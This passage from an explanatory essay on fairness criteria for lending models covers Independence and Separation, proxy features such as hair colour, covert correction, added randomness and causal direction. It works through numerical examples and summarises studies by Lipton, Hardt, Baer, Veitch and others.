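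Suppose hair types have the same shares as before, so type 1 is found in 70% of the favoured group and 20% of the disadvantaged group. The mean ratings differ by 2 and the shares by 0.5, so docking 4 points for hair type 1 closes the gap:

Favoured: 3 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2

Disadvantaged: 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2

Adding 1.8 to every prediction brings the average back to 2. Hair colour had no productive use while the lender could see race, but it is now useful because it reveals race. However, two people of the same race with the same rating now get predictions 4 points apart if their hair differs. For example, a disadvantaged applicant rated 2 gets a prediction of 3.8 with hair type 2 and −0.2 with hair type 1.

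This rule is so inaccurate that the lender would do better to ignore all information about the applicants. The lender can reduce the error by relying less on the rating, which leaves a smaller gap to correct using hair colour. The best rule of this kind gives the rating about a quarter of its former weight and subtracts about one point for hair type 1.

| Rule | Uses race as an input | Average predictions equal | Mean squared error |
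|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at face value | No | No | 1.0 |
| Rating relative to own group | Yes | Yes | 2.0 |
| A quarter of the rating, less 1 point for hair type 1 | No | Yes | 2.75 |
| Same prediction for everyone | No | Yes | 3.0 |
| Full rating, less 4 points for hair type 1 | No | Yes | 5.0 |

In this example, withholding race removes most of the relative rating's benefit. A closer stand-in for race would preserve more of it, so the lender has an incentive to look for features that reveal race, even if they don't otherwise help predict repayment.

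The hair-colour rules also do not strictly satisfy Independence, because they equalize only the groups' mean predictions. Under the 4-point rule, the favoured group's predictions form a large cluster around 0.8 and a smaller one around 4.8. The disadvantaged group's form a large cluster around 2.8 and a small one around −1.2. If the lender approves everyone with a prediction above 2, it approves 38% of the favoured group and 63% of the disadvantaged group. With a cutoff of 4, the figures are 24% and 9%. A different penalty could equalize approval rates at one cutoff, but the rates would generally differ at others.

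Baer and colleagues mention a weaker form of Independence that requires only equal mean predictions across groups, possibly with equal variances. In *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020) express full Independence as zero mutual information between group and prediction, which means that knowing one gives no information about the other. They criticise a popular method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues because it limits only the covariance between group and prediction, and so can miss nonlinear relationships.

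In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) tested that method. They use the term "disparate learning processes" for methods in which the model learns from data that include the protected attribute but does not use it when making a prediction. Their first test used 2,000 invented job candidates. The men averaged 11 years of work experience and the women five, and the women had longer hair. Past hiring had depended only on experience.

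The method brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience who would have been hired under the old practice. Some long-haired men got jobs that their experience would not have earned them.

Employers would not knowingly use hair length in a hiring model, so the second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues added a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Country of origin, interests and the other recorded features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The method changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled men's.

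The method also achieved little. A model trained without any fairness constraint admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cutoffs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

Lipton and colleagues prove that setting a separate cutoff for each group is the most accurate way to reach a given gap in approval rates. To close a gap, the lender has to reverse some of its decisions, and reversing the closest calls reduces accuracy least. It approves the best of the disadvantaged applicants it had refused and refuses the weakest of the favoured applicants it had approved, so better risks still come first within each group. A model that isn't given group membership can be as accurate only if it makes the same decisions. It can do so if the other features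 completely reveal group membership, but then it is effectively using group membership.

They repeated the comparison on five public datasets, including the Taiwanese credit-card data. On the Taiwanese data, the method lowered accuracy in predicting default from 82% to 74% and moved the ratio between the two sexes' rates of predicted default from 88% to 85%, further from equality. Separate cutoffs for each sex could equalize the rates at the same 74% accuracy. This reflects a weakness of this method more than of blind models in general, since a lender could beat 74% on these data by predicting that nobody defaults.

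Later tests on photographs show the same mechanism inside neural networks. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge traits such as whether a person was smiling or attractive, and penalized them for unequal rates between groups. The networks never received the group as an input. Yet in 71 of 72 experiments, the researchers could recover the group from the network's internal values more accurately as the penalty increased. For gender, accuracy reached 98%.

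They then estimated how many decisions would change if a network inferred the other gender for a person. For the networks with the most equal rates, up to about 30% changed, whereas retraining a network from a different random start changed about 7%. Lohaus and colleagues do not claim that every method behaves like this, and they saw much smaller effects where the penalty had barely changed the rates. Loan applications also reveal race far less clearly than photographs reveal gender, so a lending model would more often infer it incorrectly. It would treat the people whose race it got wrong like the short-haired women in the hiring test.

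Covert correction can also create bad incentives. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) observes that, in the admissions example, such a model favours applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The model therefore penalises women who enter male-dominated subfields, which may entrench the imbalance the correction was meant to reduce.

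### Careful selection in one group and random selection in the other

Independence lets a lender choose carefully in one group and at random in the other. Hardt and colleagues object to this, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls it the criterion's "laziness". Dwork, Hardt and colleagues had raised the objection earlier, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), and also worried that a decision-maker could deliberately choose unqualified members of a group so that their failure would justify turning the group away in future. In a milder variant they mention, firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

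One reply is that a lender usually has no reason to behave like this. In the example with the finer rating scale, random predictions for the disadvantaged group would raise that group's mean squared error from 2.0 to 4.0 without satisfying Independence any better. A regulator could also forbid this behavior. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proposes a stronger form of Independence that takes into account both equal rates and the usefulness of the predictions. Separate cutoffs on an accurate score satisfy both demands, because the lender then approves the applicants in each group who are most likely to repay.

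Dwork and colleagues offer a remedy that does not rely on the lender's motives. Their starting point is that similar people should get similar treatment, but they show that this can clash with equal rates. In their example, a lender has a better and a worse loan offer to advertise. Nine in ten members of a minority have low credit scores, compared with one in ten members of the majority. Suppose low scorers see the better offer with probability p and high scorers with probability q, whatever their group. Equal rates then require:

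0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q

This holds only if p = q, so the lender would have to ignore credit scores. Dwork and colleagues therefore keep the equal rates and require similar treatment only within each group. They match each disadvantaged person with one or more favoured people, keeping the matches as close as possible overall while covering the whole favoured group evenly. The lender then treats the disadvantaged person as it treats her matches.

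On the finer rating scale, the lender could do this by matching applicants of equal rank within their groups. It would pair a disadvantaged applicant rated 2 with a favoured applicant rated 4, since each is one point above their group's average. If the lender chose carefully among favoured applicants, it would automatically choose just as carefully among disadvantaged ones.

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines the objections of Dwork and Hardt and colleagues and finds the case against Independence rather weak. That seems right for careless or malicious selection, where the fault lies in how the lender ranks people within a group. The lender can meet a separate requirement about ranking and still satisfy Independence.

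A lack of data on the disadvantaged group is harder to deal with, because matching by rank does not help if the lender cannot rank the group's members well. Approval rates will still be equal, and the problem will show only when borrowers default.

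## What Separation lets a model use

Separation does detect poor predictions about one group, but Baer and colleagues show that in the loan graph it bars the credit rating, hair colour and even the interest rate, which has nothing to do with race. Because Separation takes repayment into account, one might expect it to judge features more sensibly than Independence does, admitting the credit rating, which bears on repayment, and barring hair colour, which does not. Hardt and colleagues expect something like this, writing that Separation encourages features that predict the outcome directly and prohibits using the protected attribute as a proxy for it.

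### Approval rates among repayers and defaulters

In the invented population with two levels of each feature, a lender that bases its decisions on a single feature approves the following shares of each group.

| Lender approves everyone with | Repayers, favoured | Repayers, disadvantaged | Defaulters, favoured | Defaulters, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair type 1 | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
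| High credit rating | 86.7% | 52.2% | 47.1% | 12.9% |
| Low interest rate | 54.2% | 58.0% | 29.4% | 32.3% |

In no row do the two groups' figures match, either for repayers or for defaulters, so all three features violate Separation.

Hair colour fails Separation by 50 percentage points. Within each racial group, hair colour is unrelated to repayment, so it is distributed the same way among repayers and defaulters. The lender could equalise the rates across groups by also using race, but hair colour would then not help predict repayment. Any rule that uses only hair colour and race and satisfies Separation is no better at picking out repayers than choosing applicants at random.

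The credit rating violates Separation by about 34 points. Some people with low ratings repay and some with high ratings default, so ratings vary among people with the same outcome, and race helps predict those ratings. Among people who repay, 13% of the favoured group and 48% of the disadvantaged group have a low rating. A lender that requires a high rating therefore turns away nearly half of the disadvantaged applicants who would have repaid. In the graph, the path from race through the rating to the prediction does not pass through repayment, so holding repayment fixed does not block it.

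### Why the interest rate fails

Half of each group gets the low interest rate, so Independence lets a model use this feature without adjustment. Separation holds repayment fixed. The rating and the interest rate both influence repayment, which makes it a collider, so holding it fixed creates an association between race and the interest rate through the rating.

The connection has two parts. People with a low rating are more likely to repay if their interest rate is low, so 63.6% of low-rated repayers have the low rate, compared with 52.8% of high-rated repayers. Low ratings are also more common among disadvantaged repayers than among favoured ones. The share of repayers with the low interest rate is therefore higher in the disadvantaged group:

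Favoured: 0.867 × 52.8% + 0.133 × 63.6% = 54.2%

Disadvantaged: 0.522 × 52.8% + 0.478 × 63.6% = 58.0%

The same thing happens among defaulters. Of those with a low rating, 33% have the low interest rate, compared with 25% of those with a high rating, and low ratings are again more common in the disadvantaged group.

*The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness* (Saravanakumar, 2020) likewise argues that when a model's predictions are useful but unrelated to the protected attribute, observing the outcome links the two. (The paper's definitions swap the formulas for Separation and Sufficiency, but its argument about the graph uses the right one.) The formula for approval rates also shows, without a graph, that no useful model can satisfy both Separation and Independence when base rates differ.

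The interest rate violates Separation only slightly, though, with a gap of less than four percentage points among repayers and about three among defaulters. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) defines an approximate version of Separation that allows both gaps up to a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, the lender could use the interest rate but not the rating or hair colour.

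Some tolerance is unavoidable, because nobody can verify exact equality from a sample. Woodworth and colleagues describe a sample with two repayers in one group and three in the other. The possible approval rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in one group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the other, so they can match only if the lender approves all the repayers or none. Larger samples reduce the error slowly, and in a sample of 1,000 people from the invented population, chance still typically moves the measured gap among repayers by 3.6 points, about as much as the true gap.

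Even with a tolerance, Separation still rules out some features that are unrelated to race. The better such a feature predicts repayment, the larger its violation tends to be. Among the 200 French applicants, the lender that ranked people perfectly and approved 60% of each group had true positive rates 25 percentage points apart.

### A rule that satisfies Separation

Under Independence, the lender could split the credit rating and use only the part unrelated to race. Baer and colleagues point out that this doesn't work under Separation, because every part of the rating that helps predict repayment is still connected to race once repayment is held fixed. The lender has to give race its own influence on the prediction, sized to cancel the connection through the rating, which is again a deliberate violation of faithfulness.

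The example with normally distributed ratings shows how large the influence must be. As before, the favoured group has an average rating of 3 and the disadvantaged group 1, and the ratings and the noise each have a variance of 1.

In the disadvantaged group, people who repay exactly 2 repay one more than their group's average. Ratings and noise vary equally, so on average half of the extra amount comes from a better rating and half from good luck, which gives these people an average rating of 1.5. In the favoured group, people who repay 2 repay one less than their group's average. On average, half of the shortfall comes from a lower rating and half from bad luck, so their average rating is 2.5. Among people who repay the same amount, the average rating therefore differs by one point between the groups.

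Let ρ (rho) be the share of the variation in repayment within a group that the rating explains. Here it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. For people who repay an amount y:

average rating = (1 − ρ) × group mean + ρ × y

The group affects this average only through the term (1 − ρ) × group mean, so the lender subtracts that term:

adjusted rating = rating − (1 − ρ) × group mean

Among people who repay 2, the adjusted rating now averages 1 in both groups. Among people who repay the same amount, the ratings also follow a bell curve with variance 0.5 in both groups. The two groups therefore have the same distribution of ratings for every amount repaid, so the adjusted rating satisfies Separation.

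The lender still has to convert adjusted ratings into predicted amounts. The straight line that fits best is:

prediction = 2 + 1.2 × (adjusted rating − 1)

The 1 is the average adjusted rating. The 1.2 is the covariance between the adjusted rating and the amount repaid (1.5) divided by the variance of the adjusted rating (1.25). This conversion is the same for everyone, so Separation still holds. If a disadvantaged applicant and a favoured applicant are both rated 2, their adjusted ratings are 1.5 and 0.5, which give predictions of 2.6 and 1.4.

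| Criterion | Share of group mean subtracted | Prediction for a disadvantaged applicant rated 2 | Prediction for a favoured applicant rated 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Separation | Half | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Independence | All | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Separation reduces accuracy much less than Independence here, but it also makes the lender predict more for one applicant and less for the other because of their race, although both will repay 2 on average. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and note that the corrected score depends inversely on group. The average prediction is 2.6 for the favoured group and 1.4 for the disadvantaged group, so the predicted gap is 1.2, while the true gap is 2.

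Woodworth and colleagues' general formula for the best linear rule produces the same predictions. The constraint in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) does too, but the solution printed beneath it has the wrong sign and would add to the favoured group's scores instead of subtracting from them. Woodworth and colleagues also prove that no nonlinear rule can beat the best linear one if the features, the protected attribute and the outcome are jointly normal. An attribute with only two values isn't normal, so the proof doesn't cover this example, but a nonlinear rule would lower the error only from 1.200 to 1.199.

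The correction Separation requires depends on whether the ratings are accurate, whereas Independence requires the full correction in both worlds. In the world with racially biased ratings, both groups repay 2 on average, so the gap in their ratings comes entirely from bias. People who repay 2 are average for their group, and their ratings average 3 in one group and 1 in the other. Separation therefore requires the lender to subtract the full group mean from each rating, which is also the most accurate thing to do. In the world with accurate ratings, Separation still requires half that correction, although the repayment records justify none.

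### The correction depends on how predictable repayment is

The size of the correction depends on ρ. Suppose the ratings stay the same but the noise in repayment has a variance of 1/9, 1 or 9. The final column of the table gives the increase in mean squared error over the best prediction without a fairness criterion.

| Criterion | ρ | Share of group mean subtracted | Disadvantaged applicant rated 2 | Favoured applicant rated 2 | Added error |
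|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.9 | 10% | 2.10 | 1.90 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 0.5 | 50% | 2.60 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Separation | 0.1 | 90% | 2.98 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Independence | Any | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As ρ approaches 1, the effect of luck shrinks to zero. People who repay the same amount then have the same rating, so the lender can use the rating without correcting it. Hardt and colleagues have this case in mind when they say that Separation always permits a perfect prediction.

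As ρ approaches 0, repayment within each group becomes almost pure luck. Within a group, the amount someone repaid then barely predicts their rating, so holding it fixed makes little difference. Separation therefore requires nearly the same correction as Independence, at nearly the same cost.

Real lending seems closer to this end of the range. The models that Coots and colleagues trained on a US lender's own inputs had AUCs of about 0.67, which leaves much of the variation in default unexplained. The choice between the two criteria may therefore matter less to such a lender than their definitions suggest.

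A lender can avoid much of the added error by closing only part of the gap between groups. In the example with ρ = 0.5, suppose it subtracts a quarter of the group mean instead of half. Among people who repay the same amount, the gap between the groups' average predictions falls from 1.0 to 0.56, and the error rises by only 0.04. Closing the rest of the gap adds another 0.16 to the error.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves that costs rise in this way in general, provided that the lender may choose at random between models. Xu measures violations of Separation by the conditional mutual information between prediction and group, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other among people with the same outcome. It is zero exactly when Separation holds. *FairReweighing* (2025) uses the same measure for outcomes that are amounts, which have no true and false positive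 rates to compare, and for continuous protected attributes, such as age.

Xu shows that each further reduction in the violation removes at least as much predictive information as the one before. In a test on about 45,000 records from a bank's marketing campaign, the loss rose steeply as the violation approached zero, but a model with a very small violation kept nearly all its predictive value. Because these were not loan data, the size of the effect may be different in lending, but the direction should be the same.

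### Random noise in the predictions

So far, ratings have had a variance of 1 in both groups. Suppose instead that the variance is 3 in the disadvantaged group. The rating then explains 75% of the variation in repayment in that group, compared with 50% in the favoured group.

Baer and colleagues give a general rule for such cases. Let β be the extra amount repaid for each point of rating, σ² the variance of the noise in repayment, and μ_A and ρ_A the mean rating and the value of ρ in the applicant's own group. The rule is:

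R = β × (rating − (1 − ρ_A) × μ_A) / ρ_A + Z

Dividing by ρ_A ensures that, among people who repay y, the average prediction is y in both groups. But without the last term, Z, the variance of the predictions around that average would be σ²/ρ_A, which is 2 in the favoured group and 1.33 in the disadvantaged group. The lender can't make the favoured group's predictions more precise, so it has to make the disadvantaged group's predictions less precise. It does this by adding Z, which is random noise with a variance of 0.67 for disadvantaged applicants and is zero for favoured ones.

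The noise affects the group whose rating is more informative, so two disadvantaged applicants with identical ratings get different predictions by chance. No rule that uses the rating can avoid this, because rescaling or relabeling a precise measurement doesn't make it less precise. Independence doesn't require noise, because dividing each relative rating by its group's standard deviation makes the two groups' distributions equal.

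Baer and colleagues compare the noise to "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a society that handicaps talented people to make everyone equal. Their own example also applies the noise to the group with the lower average rating.

Their derivation gives the variance of the rating, among people in one group who repay the same amount, as σ²ρ_A. It should be σ²ρ_A/β², which is the same only if β = 1. The mistake doesn't affect their rule.

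They also call the rule optimal, but the lender can improve it by moving every prediction towards the overall mean. When ratings vary equally in both groups, the rule predicts 3 and 1 for the two applicants rated 2, and its mean squared error is 2.0, which is no better than under Independence. If the lender multiplies each prediction's distance from the overall mean by 0.6, the predictions become 2.6 and 1.4 and the error falls to 1.2. This helps because people who repay an unusually large amount have usually been lucky. The original rule stretches predictions to match the amounts people actually repay, including the part due to luck, which no lender can foresee.

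The same improvement is possible when the spreads differ, using a factor of two-thirds, and gives an overall error of 1.33. Adding the noise raises the disadvantaged group's error from 1.15 to 1.44 and leaves predictions for favoured applicants unchanged.

### Ratings that do not follow a bell curve

These rules also depend on normal distributions. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, study linear models in which a feature and the outcome each have their own random component. If at most one of these components is normal, every linear rule that uses the feature violates Separation, however the lender adjusts for group. More generally, they show that a rule without randomness can satisfy Separation only if it fits the distribution of the features in a very particular way. Under mild conditions, a lender that adds randomness can satisfy Separation while still using the features.

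In neural networks trained to satisfy Separation on simulated data that were not normally distributed, a statistical test detected a violation almost every time when the networks had no random input, and much less often when they had one. But some kinds of randomness don't help. Adding independent noise to a linear model of real data about crime in US communities did not, because such noise cannot remove an existing dependence on group.

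Tang and Zhang worry about using random predictions for important decisions. Separation applies to groups, so a rule can satisfy it while treating individuals arbitrarily. Tang and Zhang also warn that users might replace the random predictions with fixed ones, which would generally violate Separation again.

Woodworth and colleagues avoid randomness by weakening Separation to "equalized correlations", which constrains only the correlations between group, score and outcome. Richard Darlington defined this form of Separation for tests in 1971. A lender can easily find the best linear rule that satisfies it, whatever the shape of the distributions. But if the outcome is repayment or default, the criterion constrains only a weighted sum of the gap between groups among repayers and the gap among defaulters, so a model can meet it by favouring one group's repayers and the other group's defaulters.

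### Spurious features in combination

Hardt and colleagues claim that Separation discourages the use of group, and this is correct under some conditions. For example, Xu proves that the best prediction that satisfies Separation is no better than the best prediction that ignores group if two conditions hold. Repayers must have the same distribution of features in both groups, as must defaulters, and each group must include both repayers and defaulters.

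Even then, the lender has to account for Separation when training the model. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, group alone predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, and a feature of this innocent kind does so 80% of the time. A model trained to make as few mistakes as possible uses only group. If the lender then adjusts that model's yes-or-no decisions to satisfy Separation, it can do no better than decide at random. A model using only the feature would have satisfied Separation and been right 80% of the time.

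The loan graph does not meet Xu's condition, because race is related to the credit rating even among people with the same outcome. Nor does Separation reliably keep out hair colour. Hair colour fails on its own, and so does the interest rate, but the lender can combine them in a rule that passes. It starts by approving everyone with the low interest rate, then makes two changes:

- It refuses 9.9% of the low-rate applicants who have hair type 2, chosen at random.
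- It approves 3.2% of the high-rate applicants who have hair type 1, also chosen at random.

The lender now approves 53.6% of repayers and 30.1% of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies Separation without looking at race. It does so by penalising a hair colour that 80% of the disadvantaged group and 30% of the favoured group have. A rule based on the interest rate alone approved disadvantaged applicants at slightly too high a rate by Separation's standard, and the lender uses hair colour as a stand-in for race to approve fewer of them. The disadvantaged group's overall approval rate falls from 50% to 46%, while the favoured group's barely changes.

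Separation can allow such a rule because the criterion depends only on A, R and Y. It accepts a spurious feature whenever that feature helps make the two groups' error rates match. Hair colour is used here in the same way as in the covert corrections that Independence can encourage when the lender may not use race.

Hardt and colleagues construct two cases to show how little group, score and repayment reveal about the features behind a prediction. In the first, the lender's most accurate score adds an applicant's financial activity to a feature that reveals group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the second, repayment depends only on income, and the most accurate score is income. Only the first lender seems to be profiling people, yet the two scores have the same joint distribution with group and repayment. Neither satisfies Separation. The score that does is financial activity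 alone in the first case, and income minus an adjustment for group in the second.

Seeing the features isn't enough to tell whether a model discriminates, either. The numbers in both cases could come from a single dataset with all three features, in which income equals financial activity plus the feature that reveals group. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that, even if everyone agrees which features are acceptable, no criterion based only on the observed data can always determine whether the most accurate model, or the most accurate one that satisfies Separation, discriminates through the unacceptable ones. That depends on which variables influence which, and people have to supply that knowledge from outside the data.

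## When comparing applicants by repayment is the right comparison

Whether Separation is a sensible requirement depends partly on which variables influence which. Separation makes most sense when the outcome influences the features, so that the model detects something that is already true. A lender instead has to predict repayment from facts that came earlier.

### Features that are effects of the outcome

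Baer and colleagues describe a favourable case for Separation, in which a website wants to show an advertisement for a programming job to users who are programmers. It knows whether each user has visited Pinterest, an image-sharing site, and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that many programmers use. Gender is the protected attribute and being a programmer is the outcome:

Pinterest visit ← gender → programmer → Stack Exchange visit

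In this graph, programmers are equally likely to visit Stack Exchange whatever their gender. A visit to Pinterest is related to programming only because it reveals gender.

For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 men and 50 of 1,000 women are programmers. Suppose also that 90% of programmers and 10% of other users visit Stack Exchange, and that 20% of men and 60% of women visit Pinterest. The website showing the advertisement could use either kind of visit to choose who sees it.

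| Website shows the advertisement to | Programmers: men | Programmers: women | Others: men | Others: women | All men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange visitors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 26% | 14% |
| People who do not visit Pinterest | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

The Stack Exchange rule satisfies Separation because the only path from gender to the visit goes through the outcome, and holding the outcome fixed blocks that path. The Pinterest rule violates Separation. Here Separation allows the informative feature and rules out the spurious one, which it did not do in the loan graph. Independence rules out both rules because each selects men and women at different rates.

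Baer and colleagues go further and conclude that no useful prediction can satisfy Independence in this case. That is true of rules that use only the Stack Exchange visit, but a group-aware rule can be useful and satisfy Independence. The website could show the advertisement to all 140 women who visit Stack Exchange and to a random 140 of the 260 men who do. About half of the people it reached would be programmers, compared with one in eight users overall. However, it would reach 90% of female programmers but only 48% of male programmers.

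### When the real cause is unseen

Baer and colleagues concede that their case is unrealistic. The website probably has data only on who clicks on the advertisement, not on who is a programmer. Since some programmers do not click, comparing men and women who clicked differs from comparing men and women who are programmers, and the Stack Exchange rule no longer satisfies Separation.

Lenders face the same difficulty. A record of on-time payments might seem to be like a visit to Stack Exchange, a sign that someone is a good borrower. But repaying next year's loan cannot influence last year's payments. A more plausible graph has an unseen cause behind both, such as how reliable a person is with money:

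race → reliability → past payments

reliability → repayment

Suppose 80% of the favoured group and 50% of the disadvantaged group are reliable. In both groups, 90% of reliable people and 20% of unreliable people have a clean payment record, and the lender approves only the people who have one. The approval rate is then 90% for reliable people and 20% for unreliable people in both groups. But the lender never observes reliability. If it compares people by repayment instead, the result depends on how closely repayment follows reliability.

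| Reliable people who repay | Unreliable people who repay | Gap in approval rates among repayers | Gap among defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 99% | 10% | 4.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 95% | 50% | 16.0 points | 13.6 points |
| 80% | 80% | 21.0 points | 21.0 points |

When 95% of reliable people and 50% of unreliable people repay, about 12% of the favoured group's repayers are unreliable people who happened to repay, compared with 34% in the disadvantaged group. The two sets of repayers differ in reliability, so there is no reason to expect equal approval rates between them. In the last row, repayment is unrelated to reliability, and the gaps are as large as the gap in overall approval rates.

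Separation is better suited to some of a lender's other questions, such as whether an applicant has given a false identity. The lender is looking for signs of something that would already have happened, and an investigation can often confirm whether it did.

### Research on the direction of cause

Researchers call a prediction task causal if the features influence the outcome, and anti-causal if the outcome influences the features, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from its symptoms.

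Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, study the detection of pneumonia from chest X-rays, with sex as the protected attribute. Pneumonia and sex both affect the image, but the signs of pneumonia look much the same in men and women. Makar and D'Amour prove that, in this setting, a model that satisfies Separation keeps the same average error when the link between sex and pneumonia changes, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia stays the same. This is because the model does equally well on men and women with the same diagnosis, so the mix of sexes among the sick doesn't affect its average error.

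They also prove that the most accurate model with this stability satisfies Separation. It violates Independence unless pneumonia is equally common in both sexes.

To test this, Makar and D'Amour took a public collection of X-rays and left out many healthy women. In the resulting training data, 90% of patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. An ordinary neural network learned to use sex as a shortcut. It was the most accurate network on patients with the same link between sex and pneumonia, but its accuracy fell quickly when that link weakened or reversed. A network trained with a penalty for violating Independence relied on sex in the opposite direction.

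The most stable network was trained on data reweighted so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated. It also came closest to satisfying Separation, closer even than a network penalized directly for violating it. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to small samples, because the direct method compares men and women separately among the sick and among the healthy. The networks processed 64 images at a time, and only about two of these would have come from men with pneumonia.

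In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider both causal tasks, where the features cause the outcome, and anti-causal tasks, where the outcome causes the features. They ask that a person's prediction stay the same if an attribute, and everything it influences, had been different. For protected attributes, this is counterfactual fairness. They prove that a prediction that meets this requirement satisfies Separation in anti-causal tasks, and Independence in causal tasks if the data are not a selected sample. The reverse does not follow, so a model can satisfy the matching criterion without being counterfactually fair.

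Veitch and colleagues ran experiments on product reviews, using a review's positive or negative tone in place of a protected attribute. A language model had to tell from a review whether the product was clothing (the anti-causal task) or predict whether readers would find the review helpful (the causal task). They built a misleading link between tone and answer into the training data, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews. Penalising violations of the matching criterion made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the anti-causal task, penalising violations of Independence made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

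*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends these results to three ways bias can enter data, each with a different matching criterion. Anthis and Veitch tested all three cases on US income data by adding an artificial protected attribute and each bias in turn. The table gives the gaps between groups for a counterfactually fair model, in percentage points.

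| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured outcome | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Independence | under 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection by outcome | Sick people and richer people are likelier to have lab tests | Separation | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection by features | A bank's customers differ from the public in finances and group | Sufficiency | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

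With selection by outcome, the counterfactually fair model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on data without the bias (86.6% against 85.7%). These experiments confirm the theory in data built to fit it. A lender cannot use them to learn which bias its own records contain.

For lending, this research mostly supports criteria other than Separation. In the loan graph, the features influence repayment, a case that Veitch and colleagues match with Independence. A bank with records only for its own customers is similar to the case in the third row of the table, which Anthis and Veitch match with Sufficiency.

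Neither match is secure, though. Anthis and Veitch assume that the protected attribute does not influence any feature that bears on the outcome, but in the loan graph, race influences the credit rating. A counterfactually fair lender could not use that rating as it stands, and Veitch and colleagues note that this kind of prediction leaves out information even when that information is useful everywhere.

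Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which excludes rules that rely on effects cancelling out, such as rating people relative to their own group. Such a rule is counterfactually fair only if people would keep the same relative rating in the other group, and Silva points out that not even an experiment could test whether they would.

The argument from stability also reverses when features influence the outcome. In the example with ratings on a bell curve, the lender satisfied Separation by subtracting half of the group mean from each rating. Suppose a recession raises the variance of the noise in repayment from 1 to 9 but leaves the ratings unchanged. Subtracting half of the mean now violates Separation, because among people who repay the same amount, the average prediction differs by 0.96 between groups. A lender that subtracts the whole group mean still satisfies Independence, because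 Independence does not depend on repayment.

### Two lenders with identical figures

A lender's records of group, prediction and repayment cannot show the direction of causation. Hardt and colleagues prove this by constructing two numerical cases, one in which the lender seems to profile applicants by group and another in which it relies on income. Each group is half the population. The favoured group is coded as +1 and the disadvantaged group as −1, while repayment is coded as +1 and default as −1.

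For the profiling lender, 88% of the favoured group and 12% of the disadvantaged group repay. Financial activity depends only on repayment. It follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. The lender's most accurate score uses both facts:

score = group + financial activity

Each fact multiplies the odds of repayment, and the result is:

P(repay | score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × score))

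For the other lender, race influences income and income influences repayment, so its most accurate score is income alone. Hardt and colleagues choose the chance of repaying at each income to match the formula above, and they give income the same distribution within each group as the profiling lender's score. In the favoured group, for example, that distribution is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 2 with a weight of 88% and the other on 0 with a weight of 12%.

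The two lenders' figures for group, score and repayment then match exactly, so testing for Independence or Separation cannot distinguish them. An applicant with a score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying at either lender, whatever her group.

To satisfy Separation, both lenders must subtract the applicant's group value from the score. At the lender that uses income, two people with the same income then get scores 2 points apart because of their race. Comparing applicants by repayment is right for the profiling lender, because the groups' repayers have the same distribution of financial activity. It is wrong for the lender that uses income, because the groups' repayers have different incomes, and income determines their risk.

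The profiling lender is also the less realistic of the two, because the financial activity it looks at has to be an effect of whether the applicant repays. This raises the same timing problem as past payments.

### Repayment as signal plus chance

Baer and colleagues object to Separation mainly because of the role chance plays in outcomes. They divide an outcome into a signal, which the applicant's characteristics determine, and noise, which nobody can foresee. For a loan, the signal is the true chance of repaying, given everything known about the applicant. The best a lender can do is learn this chance for each applicant, but a model that does so generally violates Separation.

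In the invented population with two levels of each feature, everyone's true chance of repaying depends only on credit rating and interest rate. Suppose the lender knows these chances and approves everyone whose chance is at least 70%. The table compares this rule with one that satisfies Separation by approving 83% of repayers and 44% of defaulters in both groups.

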